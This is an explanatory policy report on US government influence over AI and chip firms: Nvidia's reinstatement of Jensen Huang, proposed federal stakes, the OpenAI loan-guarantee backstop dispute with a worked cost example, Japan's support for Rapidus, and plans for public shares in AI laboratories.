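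Nvidia's share price fell to just over half its October peak, and the wider stock market had one of its worst weeks since 2008. Current and former employees, investors and Elon Musk signed a petition for Huang's return. Huang wrote online that he would be "honored" to come back, but the board replied that it did not intend to reinstate him.

The board changed its mind within days. Trump administration officials spent the weekend of 21 and 22 November planning how to bring Huang back, according to CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO*. An anonymous source in WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* said Vice President JD Vance made Trump's case to the directors. On Sunday, Trump posted that reinstating Huang would be best for Nvidia and the country. The board decided to reinstate him that day and announced it on Monday 23 November, and Nvidia's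 shares rose 31%.

Nvidia said its directors voted unanimously for Huang's return after several meetings with him satisfied them of his candour and ability to lead. They were also confident, based on "input from senior levels of the United States government", that his return posed no national security risk. Independent directors would continue an investigation, a new board committee would oversee export controls, and Nvidia would hire a chief compliance officer.

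Trump was less careful, telling CNBC that "the board decided to do what we wanted them to do" and that he thought his intervention had been very important. According to Mint's *Jensen Huang is back at Nvidia as CEO*, Trump said he had spoken "directly and indirectly" with the board, and that the directors had wanted to know whether there was a national security problem. His administration told them there was not. Trump also cited the attorney general's confirmation that officials had no evidence that Huang had broken the law.

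That assurance is limited, because someone can be a security risk without having broken any law, and the government was still investigating one of Nvidia's customers. On the day Huang returned, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its entity list, so American companies will probably be refused licences to do business with it.

Critics suspected that the administration's real concern was the stock market. Nidhi Hegde of the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against corporate concentration, argued that the administration needed AI stocks to keep rising so it could take credit for the gains. Trump conceded that the previous week's losses had "probably" affected his thinking. He also has a personal interest, since his financial disclosures show tens of millions of dollars in Nvidia shares. The White House replied that outside institutions manage his investments independently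 and denied any conflict of interest.

The directors had commercial reasons to bring Huang back, but the falling share price and the support from staff and investors were already apparent when they turned him down. The clearest change after that was the administration's effort over the weekend. The timing is decent evidence that the effort mattered, but it cannot show whether the directors gave in to pressure or received an answer that only the government could give.

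### What the hearings added

Huang met House lawmakers behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on 1 December. According to Representative Ro Khanna, Huang told them that Vance had lobbied Nvidia's directors to reinstate him (Lotz 2026, *Huang told lawmakers Vance urged Nvidia board to reinstate him*).

Two days later, Huang gave a milder version under oath before the Senate Banking Committee. He said that Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job and had said he "would be delighted" if Huang came back, and that Vance had called once. In testimony quoted in The New Republic's *Nvidia CEO Admits to Secret Phone Calls With Trump and Vance*, Huang said that Vance had offered the board access to administration officials, who were willing to give assurances that his return would not pose a security risk.

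IBTimes UK's *'Vance Called Me'* points out that this does not settle whether Vance spoke to the directors himself. But it changes the picture Trump gave, in which the board had a question and the government answered it. If Huang's account is right, Vance was offering a favourable answer, perhaps before the directors had asked for one. That would not be much of a security review, because he had already said what he would conclude.

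Huang did not describe any threat, so the evidence of one is weaker than at Intel, where the company's own documents record a government lawyer's warning against refusing the deal. Primack (2026), in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*, wrote that Trump has already proved he can "bully" Nvidia's board. The public record supports a weaker claim, that the president wanted an outcome, his officials worked for it, and the board delivered it.

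The hearings also raised doubts about how much the government could have known when it gave its assurances. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified privately on 2 December. Lawmakers said afterwards that he had contradicted Huang and left them doubting the company's export compliance, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Huang told senators he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that the company had complied with export controls. A Justice Department official repeated on 3 December that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

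The directors, who know best why they changed their minds, have not testified. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, wants the committee to subpoena them. Five Democratic senators have asked which officials took part and what they promised. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that the committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

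### The proposal for a federal stake in Nvidia

On the day Huang returned, Trump told CNBC that he would have "loved" to take a stake in Nvidia but worried about legal problems such as insider trading. The worry is sensible because the government decides which chips Nvidia may sell to China, so it would often know before other investors about decisions that could move the share price. The next day Trump told the New York Post that it was "probably not too late", according to Hindustan Times. On 1 December Semafor reported that senior White House officials thought people should take his comments seriously. Trump had not yet raised the idea with Nvidia.

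The government has no obvious way to get the shares. The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* notes that the Intel deal converted grants into equity, and that Nvidia has received no comparable funding. Nvidia has roughly 24 billion shares, so buying a tenth of the company would have cost about $400 billion at the price after Huang's return, around 45 times what the government agreed to pay for its Intel stake. Congress would almost certainly have to approve spending on that scale, and Democrats, who won control of it in the midterm elections, plan to investigate the government's existing stakes.

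Nvidia could still give up shares for something other than cash, as it agreed to give up revenue in exchange for licences. Primack argues that Trump now has leverage over Huang, who owes him a lot. Huang did not seem keen on government ownership of AI companies when he discussed it in June 2026. He told Fortune (2026) that Americans already benefit from such companies through their investments, taxes and jobs.

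### Whether shares add influence or record it

The three companies below show how little a government's formal rights may reveal about its influence.

| | Intel | U.S. Steel | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim on gains | About 8% of the shares, plus a conditional warrant | None | None in the company, but a cut of certain sales to China |
| Shareholder votes | Normally cast as the board recommends | None from the golden share | None |
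| Veto | None | Over named decisions | None |
| Informal influence | Unpaid grants, and the president's demand that the chief executive resign | Warnings that it might use the veto | Export licences, investigations and the president's support for Huang |

The government was already influencing Intel before it owned any shares, when Trump demanded that Lip-Bu Tan resign and the Commerce Department held back money that Intel had earned. GBH (2025) reported Trump saying that Tan had arrived "wanting to keep his job" and had left after handing the country $10 billion. The deal gave the government a largely passive holding and removed the milestones that had allowed it to withhold grants, so it formally has less control over what Intel builds than it had before it became a shareholder.

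The administration owned no shares in Nvidia, but it got the company's directors to reverse themselves in a weekend. A 10% shareholder could not have forced that. A shareholder who wants to overrule a board usually has to persuade the owners of most of the shares to replace the directors, which can take months.

These cases suggest that shares mostly reflect influence a government already has, though they can make that influence last longer. The government's leverage over Intel would have shrunk with each grant payment, and the government exchanged it for shares. Its power to stop the U.S. Steel sale would have ended at closing, and it exchanged that power for a veto. Unlike Trump's friendship with Huang, the shares and the veto will pass to the next president.

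Tan's call to Lutnick is the best evidence that shares add some influence of their own, because he made it a year after the deal, when the government had already paid most of the money. He may well have been consulting his largest shareholder before selling new stock, but he may equally have wanted to stay on good terms with an official whose department had once withheld his company's grants. One phone call is not enough to tell which reason mattered more.

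A federal stake in Nvidia would probably add little to the power officials already have over its board. It would do more to change their incentives, because approving or refusing a chip sale would raise or lower the value of the government's shares.

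## Loan guarantees and the dispute over a federal backstop for OpenAI

In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested that the US government could guarantee the loans that pay for AI chips. Within about a day, she and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, both said that OpenAI did not want a guarantee for its data centres. A guarantee is worth a great deal to a borrower with uncertain prospects, though it can look like a small favour because it costs the government nothing at first.

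### How a guarantee lowers the cost of borrowing

Suppose a company wants to borrow $10 billion for one year. It has a 10% chance of defaulting, and if it does, the lender will recover $4 billion by selling the company's assets. The lender could earn a safe 4% by buying government debt instead. Assume the lender is risk-neutral, which means it cares only about the average outcome.

Government debt would turn the lender's $10 billion into $10.4 billion, so it needs to get $10.4 billion on average from the company. If *r* is the interest rate, then:

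0.9 × $10 billion × (1 + *r*) + 0.1 × $4 billion = $10.4 billion

The recovered assets contribute $0.4 billion to that average, so repayments must contribute the other $10 billion. The company has only a 90% chance of repaying, so it has to owe $11.11 billion, which makes the interest rate about 11.1%.

If the government guarantees both principal and interest at no charge, the lender gets repaid even if the borrower defaults, so it will accept 4% interest.

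| | No guarantee | Free guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rate | 11.1% | 4% |
| Company repays if it survives | $11.11 billion | $10.4 billion |
| Lender receives if the company defaults | $4 billion | $10.4 billion |
| Government loses if the company defaults | Nothing | $6.4 billion |
| Government's expected cost | Nothing | $640 million |

The government loses $6.4 billion on a default because it pays the lender $10.4 billion and recovers $4 billion from the assets. A 10% chance of that loss gives an expected cost of $640 million. The company saves $711 million if it survives and nothing if it defaults, since in a default it loses its assets with or without the guarantee. Its expected saving is 90% of $711 million, which is also $640 million. The guarantee moves the cost of default from the borrower to taxpayers without reducing it.

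A guarantee on a longer loan might reduce the cost somewhat, because a company that pays 4% a year is less likely to run out of cash than one that pays 11%. But the lender has less reason to check whether the project makes sense, and the borrower can afford projects it would otherwise have dropped. Which effect is larger depends on the borrower and the government's conditions.

A guarantee also lets the company borrow more. Without one, a lender that wanted to be certain of repayment at 4% interest would lend only about $3.85 billion, since the assets might sell for no more than $4 billion. With a guarantee, the lender will provide the full $10 billion, and shareholders can put in less of their own money.

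### How the federal budget records the cost

Until the early 1990s, the federal budget recorded loans and guarantees as cash came in and went out. A guarantee looked free until the borrower defaulted, perhaps under a later president, while a direct loan looked as expensive as a grant in its first year, even if the borrower was almost certain to repay. The Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990 required the budget to use a forecast of what each loan or guarantee will cost over its whole life instead.

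The agency predicts the fees it will collect, the defaults it will pay for and the money it will recover. It converts those amounts to their value today using the interest rates on Treasury debt. The result, which leaves out administrative costs, is the *subsidy cost*. In the example, an expected loss of $640 million in a year is worth about $615 million today. Congress normally must provide that amount before the agency can commit to the guarantee, although some programmes let the borrower pay it as a fee. The budget then records the cost as the lender pays out the loan.

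The recorded cost depends on the agency's default forecast. If the agency estimates a 2% chance of default when the true chance is 10%, it records a cost of about $123 million, and the other $492 million does not appear in the budget. If Congress has set aside $615 million, the error also lets the agency guarantee five of these loans instead of one, at a true expected cost to taxpayers of about $3.1 billion.

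An underestimate of default risk may go unnoticed for years. A borrower with a 10% chance of default will probably repay, which makes a 2% estimate look correct. Even with ten such borrowers, there is about a one-in-three chance that all of them would repay if their defaults were independent. Agencies have to revise their estimates every year, but a standing appropriation covers any increase in expected cost without another vote in Congress.

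Default rates on AI data centres would be particularly hard to forecast. The industry has borrowed on this scale for only a few years, and many borrowers depend on the same few customers, so they could default together. The 1990 law also leaves out market risk, which explains the wide gap between the Congressional Budget Office's two estimates for 2027.

### What OpenAI asked for in October 2025

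On 27 October, nine days before Friar spoke, OpenAI made its requests for public money in a letter from Lehane (2025), its chief global affairs officer, to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Most of the letter is about electricity. China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States added 51, and Lehane wanted a national target of 100 gigawatts a year.

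For data centres, Lehane requested a tax credit. The Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, part of the CHIPS Act, refunds 35% of what a company spends on a chip factory. He wanted the White House to work with Congress to extend it to chipmakers' suppliers, grid equipment, AI servers and AI data centres.

Lehane also asked for "grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans, or loan guarantees", but for manufacturers. He meant producers of copper, aluminium, electrical steel, rare earths and chip materials, especially where China was distorting the market, and makers of grid parts such as transformers and cables. The money could come at first from the Energy Department's Loan Programs Office and the Defense Production Act, which lets the government finance industries it needs for national defence. He also wanted federal loans and grants for power lines, and a national reserve of raw materials.

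Lehane did not ask in the letter for the government to guarantee OpenAI's debts or loans for data centres. But the tax credit might have been worth more than a guarantee. On a $10 billion data centre, the credit would come to $3.5 billion if all the spending qualified, compared with $640 million for the one-year guarantee in the example. A ten-year guarantee would be worth more than the one-year guarantee, though perhaps still less than the credit. OpenAI would have received much of the credit's benefit indirectly, through lower rents, because other companies own many of the buildings it uses.

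In the same letter, Lehane proposed that AI companies that voluntarily work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, should get protection from state rules on the safety and security of frontier models. OpenAI was asking the same official for financial help and for relief from state safety regulation, although Lehane did not make either request depend on the other.

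### Friar's remark and the corrections

Friar spoke about how to finance chips at a Wall Street Journal event on 5 November. According to the transcript in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI Sarah Friar sparks firestorm* (2025), she said OpenAI was looking for an "ecosystem" of banks, private equity and maybe governments. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal subsidy, Friar said she meant "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen", which would cut the cost of financing and increase "the loan to value", the share of a purchase that a borrower can fund with debt. The interviewer then asked if that meant a federal backstop for chip investment, and she answered "Exactly."

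She was vaguer about whether OpenAI had asked for one. She said the White House often sought the company's views, but there was "nothing to announce".

"Chip investment" could mean building factories that make chips or buying chips for data centres. Friar's words fit the second meaning better. Lenders use her term "loan to value" for loans secured on an asset, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI walks back statement it wants a government 'backstop'* places her answer in a discussion of how OpenAI could keep buying the newest chips before its competitors. In *OpenAI discussed government loan guarantees for chip plants, not data centers* (2025), Reuters also took her to mean the chips in OpenAI's data centres.

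Friar posted a correction on LinkedIn the same day. She wrote that OpenAI was "not seeking a government backstop for our infrastructure commitments" and that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point". Her point, she said, was that industry and government both had to play their part in building industrial capacity. The post withdrew the idea but did not explain what else she could have meant earlier, when she described a guarantee, said what it would do to the cost of debt, and agreed that it would be federal.

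On 6 November, Altman wrote on X, "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters," and added that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions. He said OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees only for chip factories in the United States, in response to a government appeal to the whole industry. Reuters reported that OpenAI had not formally applied for any. Altman argued that if OpenAI failed, other companies would carry on and the economy would be fine.

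He left room for governments to build and own computing capacity themselves, or to contract to buy a lot of it. CIOL (2025) reports his view that the gains should then go to the government. He thought cheaper capital could reasonably support this capacity.

Altman also had to explain a remark of his own. In a podcast released on the day of Friar's interview, he had said that, given AI's likely economic impact, "the government ends up as the insurer of last resort", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won’t Get a Bailout?*. In his post, he said he meant catastrophes that only a government could handle, such as a national cyberattack using AI. It is sensible for a government to insure against these, but this explanation doesn't quite fit his original remark, which was about economic impact.

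A day later he defended the tax credit as "super different than loan guarantees to OpenAI", according to Business Day (2025). He said that rebuilding American industry would help everyone in the sector, "including us".

| Support | Who would receive it | Who raised it | OpenAI's later position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% tax credit for AI data centres and servers | Owners of data centres, server makers | Lehane, October 2025 | Altman defended it |
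| Grants, loans or guarantees for metals, chip materials and grid parts | Manufacturers | Lehane, October 2025 | Not withdrawn |
| Federal loans and grants for power lines | Utilities and grid companies | Lehane, October 2025 | Not withdrawn |
| Guarantee on loans for chips | Whoever borrows to buy the chips | Friar, 5 November 2025 | Friar and Altman disowned it |
| Guarantees for US chip factories | Factory owners | Altman, 6 November 2025 | Altman supported it but had not applied |
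| Computing capacity that the government owns or buys | The government | Altman, 6 November 2025 | Lehane argued for government-controlled capacity in May 2026 |

OpenAI thus disowned one of the six items. Even there, it is unclear whether Altman's phrase "OpenAI datacenters" included data centres that OpenAI rents. Other companies owe much of the debt behind OpenAI's computing, and Warren (2026) cites a Financial Times estimate that OpenAI's partners had borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centres for it. A guarantee for one of those partners would not legally be a guarantee for OpenAI, but it would lower the cost of OpenAI's computing.

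In a letter to congressional leaders on 26 May 2026, Lehane (2026) returned to the last item, arguing that the government needs a dedicated supply of chips, data centres and power under its own control. He compared this to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the federal stock of crude oil. He asked for no loan or guarantee and named no sum. OpenAI would presumably gain if Congress agreed, since the government would run models from companies like OpenAI on the new machines. But even if OpenAI failed, the government would own or control something useful, which is more than it would have after paying out on a guarantee.

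### What the White House and Senator Warren said

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote on 6 November that "There will be no federal bailout for AI." He posted this before Altman's statement, so he was responding to Friar. He said the government wanted to make permitting and power generation easier. Sacks ruled out a rescue but did not mention guarantees made in advance. Other officials, speaking anonymously the next day, were more precise. Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) reported them as saying that the administration had no plans to consider a financial backstop and that the idea was "not on the table".

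That seems to conflict with an executive order President Trump had signed on 23 July 2025. In it, he told the Commerce Department to launch an initiative to provide financial support for large data centre projects and the equipment that powers them. According to Buffa, Potash and colleagues (2025) at the law firm Latham & Watkins, the possible forms of support include loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and contracts to buy a project's output. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *President Trump Orders Expedited Permitting for Data Centers* describes the order the same way. The officials may have meant that no guarantee was planned for OpenAI or any other particular company. They did not say that the administration had dropped guarantees from the July initiative.

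Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Sacks and Kratsios on 18 November. In the letter, which the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published, she asked what help they planned to give AI companies and whether they would use the CHIPS tax credit or the Defense Production Act to provide it. She also asked whether officials had met OpenAI to discuss a backstop and whether anyone had drawn up plans for an "explicit or implicit" one. She set a deadline of 1 December.

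Warren supports loan guarantees in general but objected to the public taking the risk while shareholders keep the profit. She suspected OpenAI of deliberately entangling itself with the government and the economy until a rescue became unavoidable. Her evidence does not fully support that accusation. OpenAI's large losses and complicated deals would make a rescue more tempting, but a company that expected fast growth and never considered a rescue might have signed the same deals.

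Warren also overstated what the October letter asked for. She wrote that OpenAI wanted the Defense Production Act to provide guarantees or grants "that could prop up its risky investments in commercial data centers". Lehane had asked for that money to go to manufacturers of metals, chip materials and grid parts. Cheaper transformers would help OpenAI, but they would also help everyone else who needs them.

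Sacks had still not answered when Warren wrote to Altman on 28 January 2026. She noted that Altman's November post rejected guarantees for OpenAI but not for the industry. She asked whether OpenAI stood by everything in the October letter, how much a guarantee would reduce its interest costs, and whether it would share any resulting gains with taxpayers. OpenAI's later offer of shares is relevant to the last question. The company had until 13 February to reply, and no reply appears to be public.

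Her January letter includes an estimate that OpenAI could fall up to $300 billion short of its spending commitments. OpenAI had committed about $1.4 trillion over eight years and projected sales of $100 billion in 2028 and $200 billion in 2030. If sales are $200 billion a year from 2029 to 2033, the total from 2028 to 2033 is $1.1 trillion, which is $300 billion less than the commitments. Including the $90 billion that OpenAI expected across 2026 and 2027 reduces the shortfall to about $210 billion. Both figures assume that OpenAI meets very ambitious sales targets and can spend all of its revenue on computing, with nothing going to salaries. The real gap could easily be larger, and investors would have to fill it.

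### Whether chip factories are different

Altman had some good reasons for distinguishing a guarantee for a chip factory from one for "private-benefit datacenter buildouts". Congress had already approved guarantees for chip factories in the CHIPS Act, which set aside $75 billion for loans and loan guarantees, according to TipRanks. The United States also depends on Taiwan for its most advanced chips, and a domestic factory can supply phone makers, carmakers and the armed forces, whereas a data centre built for OpenAI serves one company.

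The difference shrinks if OpenAI is the factory's main customer. Suppose a factory with many customers has a 2% chance of default, and an identical factory that sells mostly to OpenAI has a 10% chance because it would probably fail if OpenAI stopped buying. With the other numbers from the earlier example, a free guarantee would cost the government an expected $128 million for the first factory and $640 million for the second. The extra $512 million is the expected cost of protecting the second factory's lenders against the risk that OpenAI stops buying, even though OpenAI has borrowed nothing.

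A loan guarantee first benefits the factory's owner, whose interest bill falls. OpenAI will get most of that saving if several factories compete for its orders, or if its contract ties the price to production costs. If chips are scarce, the owner can keep prices up and take most of the saving. OpenAI still gains in that case, because the factory making its chips would not have existed without the guarantee.

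The factory's other advantage is that it could sell to customers outside AI, which would help it in a slump across the whole industry. Apple or a carmaker could order chips from it, though this might require an expensive change of product. If OpenAI alone got into trouble, demand from other AI companies would keep either building in use, and an empty data centre would probably find a new tenant before the factory found new customers.

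Altman's distinction holds for the project's public purpose but much less well for its risk. A government that wanted to finance chip factories without insuring OpenAI could limit the share of output that any one customer buys, or charge a fee that reflects that customer's chance of failure. It would also have to include the customer's finances in its default estimate. If it looked only at the factory's own record, it would misjudge the risk of default, and the budget would not show the error.

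### Federal loans for power plants and grids

The Energy Department already lends to companies that will supply electricity to data centres, broadly as Lehane wanted. In July 2026 it completed a $3.26 billion loan for about 100 transmission projects in Texas, where data centres are pushing up demand, according to *Trump finalizes $3 billion loan to upgrade Texas grid* (Patteson, 2026).

A much larger programme came the month before. McDermott and Daly (2026), in *Trump administration announces $17.5 billion in loans*, report that the department will finance components that take years to make for ten large nuclear reactors, but not the reactors' construction. Officials justified the loans by the power needs of data centres. Seven utilities and energy companies had signed letters of intent in June, and the department planned to choose five sites from these, with two reactors each. Construction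 could start by 2030, with the reactors running in the mid-2030s.

In November 2025 the department had also lent $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, whose output Microsoft has agreed to buy for 20 years. This is the closest of the three to a data centre loan because the plant's one customer is a large technology company. Microsoft is very profitable and very unlikely to default, so the risk to taxpayers comes more from the restart than from the AI business.

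The department calls much of this lending "loan guarantees", which can mislead because the lender is often the Federal Financing Bank, an arm of the Treasury. When the department guarantees a loan from the bank, no private lender is involved, and the public bears the same risk as with an ordinary government loan.

These loans expose taxpayers to AI less than a guarantee on a data centre would. If OpenAI or a rival cancelled its plans, other customers could still use the power lines. A regulated utility can usually recover the cost of approved lines through all its customers' bills, so households would bear part of the losses from an AI slump before the Treasury did. The reactors have more problems. The only two large American reactors built from scratch in recent decades, at Plant Vogtle in Georgia, were years late and billions of dollars over budget. The new ones will use the same design,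 and by the time they open, the data centres that prompted them will have found other power or closed. Energy Secretary Chris Wright expects costs to fall when companies build many reactors, which is plausible, but the utilities have not yet started building.

### Shares, guarantees and a veto at Rapidus

Japan has gone further than the United States in combining these instruments in a single company. Rapidus, founded in 2022 with backing from Toyota, Sony and other large Japanese firms, aims to start mass-producing 2-nanometre chips, among the most advanced in production, at a new plant in Hokkaido in 2027. Japan has not made chips anywhere near this advanced, so private lenders have had little reason to finance the project without government help.

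The Japanese government first supported the chipmaker Rapidus with subsidies. In 2025 parliament passed a law that also lets the state buy shares in companies like Rapidus and guarantee their loans, through a public body, the Information-technology Promotion Agency. In February 2026 Rapidus announced about ¥268 billion of new capital, of which ¥100 billion came from the government and the rest from private companies. The government also arranged to hold a golden share, which carries a veto over major decisions, partly to keep the technology from coming under foreign control.

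Loan guarantees come last in the economy ministry's November 2025 plan for Rapidus. Banks would start large-scale, state-guaranteed lending in the fiscal year that begins in April 2027. The ministry planned about ¥2.9 trillion in total public support up to that fiscal year, so the shares are a small part of it.

The shares let the government benefit if the company succeeds, as a warrant would, and the veto can outlast the loans. But neither limits the government's losses. If the plant fails, the government will have to repay the banks, and its shares will probably be worthless. Japan is also exposed to a single company with no record of mass production, while the American energy loans are spread over many borrowers, mostly established utilities.

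In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI resembled Rapidus more than a utility because it was losing money and needed far more capital than its sales could provide. The guarantee Friar described included no shares or veto for the government, which made it a worse deal for taxpayers than the one Japan made.

### Guarantees for AI data centres by December 2026

By early December 2026 the federal government had announced no loan guarantee for an AI data centre, for OpenAI or anyone else. The closest it had come to a proposal was Trump's July 2025 order, which listed loan guarantees as a possible form of support but named no project or sum.

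Critics have looked for a backstop in the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a bill to speed up permits, which the Senate passed in November 2026 and sent to the House. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, call it a "covert" bailout, a term they take from the law professor Cheryl Block for help that comes through looser rules, tax relief or protection from competition. They concede that the bill contains no explicit language making taxpayers rescue AI companies. Faster permits would lower the industry's costs but would not oblige anyone to repay a lender, and a definition of "bailout" broad enough to include them would also cover most industrial policy.

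OpenAI instead turned to a private guarantor, Nvidia. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a ten-year lease on an enormous data centre in Ohio, with Nvidia guaranteeing part of the financing, according to Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026). SB Energy, part of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, will build and own it. Perera's *Who Pays First* (2026) sets out the terms from company filings. Nvidia agreed to provide guarantees for nine buildings, up to a total of $105 billion. Each guarantee starts only when its building is ready, and Nvidia expects the first to be ready in its fiscal year beginning in January 2028. Nvidia pays the main sum only if the tenant defaults and fails to remedy the default. By 17 November 2026 Nvidia had paid nothing under the guarantees.

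This is much the same service that Friar described. The cap is about ten times what the US government had committed to all its equity stakes by February 2026. Unlike the government, Nvidia profits when OpenAI uses its chips, which gives it a reason to take the risk. The arrangement also makes Nvidia's finances depend more on OpenAI's, and the administration has shown that it will not ignore Nvidia's troubles.

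The federal government is involved in the Ohio project in other ways. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* describes $33.3 billion of Japanese funding for gas-fired power plants there, under a US-Japan trade agreement. The department is leasing the land, a former uranium enrichment site, to an affiliate of SB Energy, which has agreed to pay for faster clean-up. As a landlord, the government could lose rent and be left with a half-finished site, but it has not promised to repay any loans.

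Pressure for a real guarantee could return if private lenders lose confidence. Horowitz's *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem* cites a Reuters report on CoreWeave, a cloud company that supplies OpenAI and has about $50 billion of debt. By late November 2026, the price of insuring that debt against default had already reached 1,314 basis points, or 13.14% of the insured amount each year. At that price, a free federal guarantee on $10 billion of CoreWeave's debt would be worth about $1.3 billion a year, twice the figure in the worked example. The expected loss is lower than this because part of the price is a reward for bearing risk, but CoreWeave would save the whole amount.

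Opponents on the left and right want to rule out a federal backstop in advance. The Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) urged Democrats on 20 November to reject public funds for the industry under any circumstances. Horowitz, a conservative columnist, warned ten days later that Washington was moving back toward the bailouts of 2008. Congress has not passed a ban, and Sacks's statement does not bind the administration or its successors.

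## Proposals to give the public shares in AI laboratories

Sam Altman suggested to President Trump in early 2025 that the government should own part of the AI industry, and he raised the idea again with senior officials in the spring of 2026, according to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*. AI companies would donate the shares. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to take half of each large AI company.

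Public shares can serve three different aims. They can give citizens part of the industry's profits, give the public a say in what the laboratories do, or give a laboratory a powerful owner that doesn't want it to fail. Critics suspect OpenAI wants the last of these.

### OpenAI's fund and the 5% offer

In April 2026, OpenAI published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a set of policy ideas that it called "intentionally early and exploratory". One of them is a Public Wealth Fund, which would give every citizen, including people with no investments, a stake in AI-driven growth. OpenAI suggested that the fund could invest both in AI companies and in the many other firms that use AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens, according to the passage reproduced in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. It left policymakers and AI companies to work out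 where the fund's first money would come from. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a*, reported that some critics thought the paper's ideas were a cover for "regulatory nihilism".

On 2 July, the Financial Times reported that Altman wanted the leading AI companies to each give the US government a 5% stake (Moon, 2026). The report relied on unnamed sources, who described the talks as early. Investors had valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March, which made a 5% stake worth $42.6 billion. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026) put the same share of Anthropic at $48.25 billion. When CNBC (2026) asked Trump on 2 July whether the report was true, he talked about Intel instead.

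### Sanders's bill for half of the industry

Sanders released the text of his American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* describes a one-time 50% tax, paid in stock, on companies with at least $200 million a year in sales from AI services, AI data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. A company that paid with new shares would have to double its share count to give the public half, halving its current shareholders' stake.

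A company with large businesses outside AI, such as Google, would have 90 days to split them off. The separated companies could not share directors, and the AI company could not lend to the others, according to Leddy in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. The bill would keep taxing companies that moved abroad if they were still managed and controlled in the United States or kept most of the same shareholders. Critics quoted by The Center Square still expect the bill to drive AI companies offshore and put American ones at a disadvantage.

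Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. Half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic would have been worth about $0.9 trillion at their mid-2026 valuations, or roughly an eighth of the total. The rest would have to come from chipmakers, cloud companies and the AI businesses of other technology firms.

His office also promises, misleadingly, that the companies and not the federal government would bear the losses if their value fell. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, so it would have no investment to lose, but a fund that owned half of an AI company would bear half of any fall in its value.

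### What Cabinet members discussed in June

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put donated shares into Trump Accounts, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund, according to *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (Mueller, 2026). Congress created these tax-deferred investment accounts for American children in 2025, and they hold index funds. Bessent sees the accounts as a way to reach the 38% of households that own no shares (Fortune, 2026). Altman's original idea combined them with something like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend.

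| Design | Who would hold the shares | Would they vote? | How the public would be paid | Law needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's April paper | A public fund | OpenAI did not say | Returns paid directly to citizens | Probably an act of Congress to create the fund |
| Reported 5% offer | A government-run fund | Undecided | Undecided, though earlier talks included a household dividend | Probably an act of Congress |
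| Sanders bill | A Treasury trust fund under a seven-member commission | Yes | 5% of the fund's value each year, for direct payments and public services | The bill itself |
| Bessent's preference | Children, through Trump Accounts | Undecided | Savings that grow until adulthood | Probably a change to the 2025 law |
| Lutnick's preference | A type of sovereign wealth fund | Undecided | Undecided | Probably an act of Congress |

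A donation of shares would not require money from Congress, but it would probably still require congressional approval. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, made this point to Nolan (2026) in *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI*. He thought the administration might instead use an existing or new government-affiliated body. In February 2025, Trump ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund, but they dropped the idea that year over concerns about the national debt. Tad DeHaven, the Cato Institute analyst, argues that a president cannot create such a fund by executive order.

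### How much the public would receive

A 5% stake in OpenAI would have been worth about $125 for each of the roughly 340 million people in the United States. Adding 5% of Anthropic raises that to about $267. These are one-off amounts. A fund that held both stakes and paid out 5% of its value each year would pay each person about $13 a year.

Each person would receive more if more companies were included and fewer people shared the money. In Patterson and Mallaby's Council on Foreign Relations podcast, *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Sebastian Mallaby imagined the government taking 5% of the 12 biggest American companies involved in AI, including Apple, and dividing it among people under 18. Each would get a little under $20,000. He doubted that this would make up for a career that AI had badly damaged.

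Sanders's bill is the only proposal that offers everyone a substantial yearly payment. A 5% payout from $7 trillion is $350 billion, or just over $1,000 a person. Paying that to everyone would leave nothing for the health care, education and housing that the bill also mentions.

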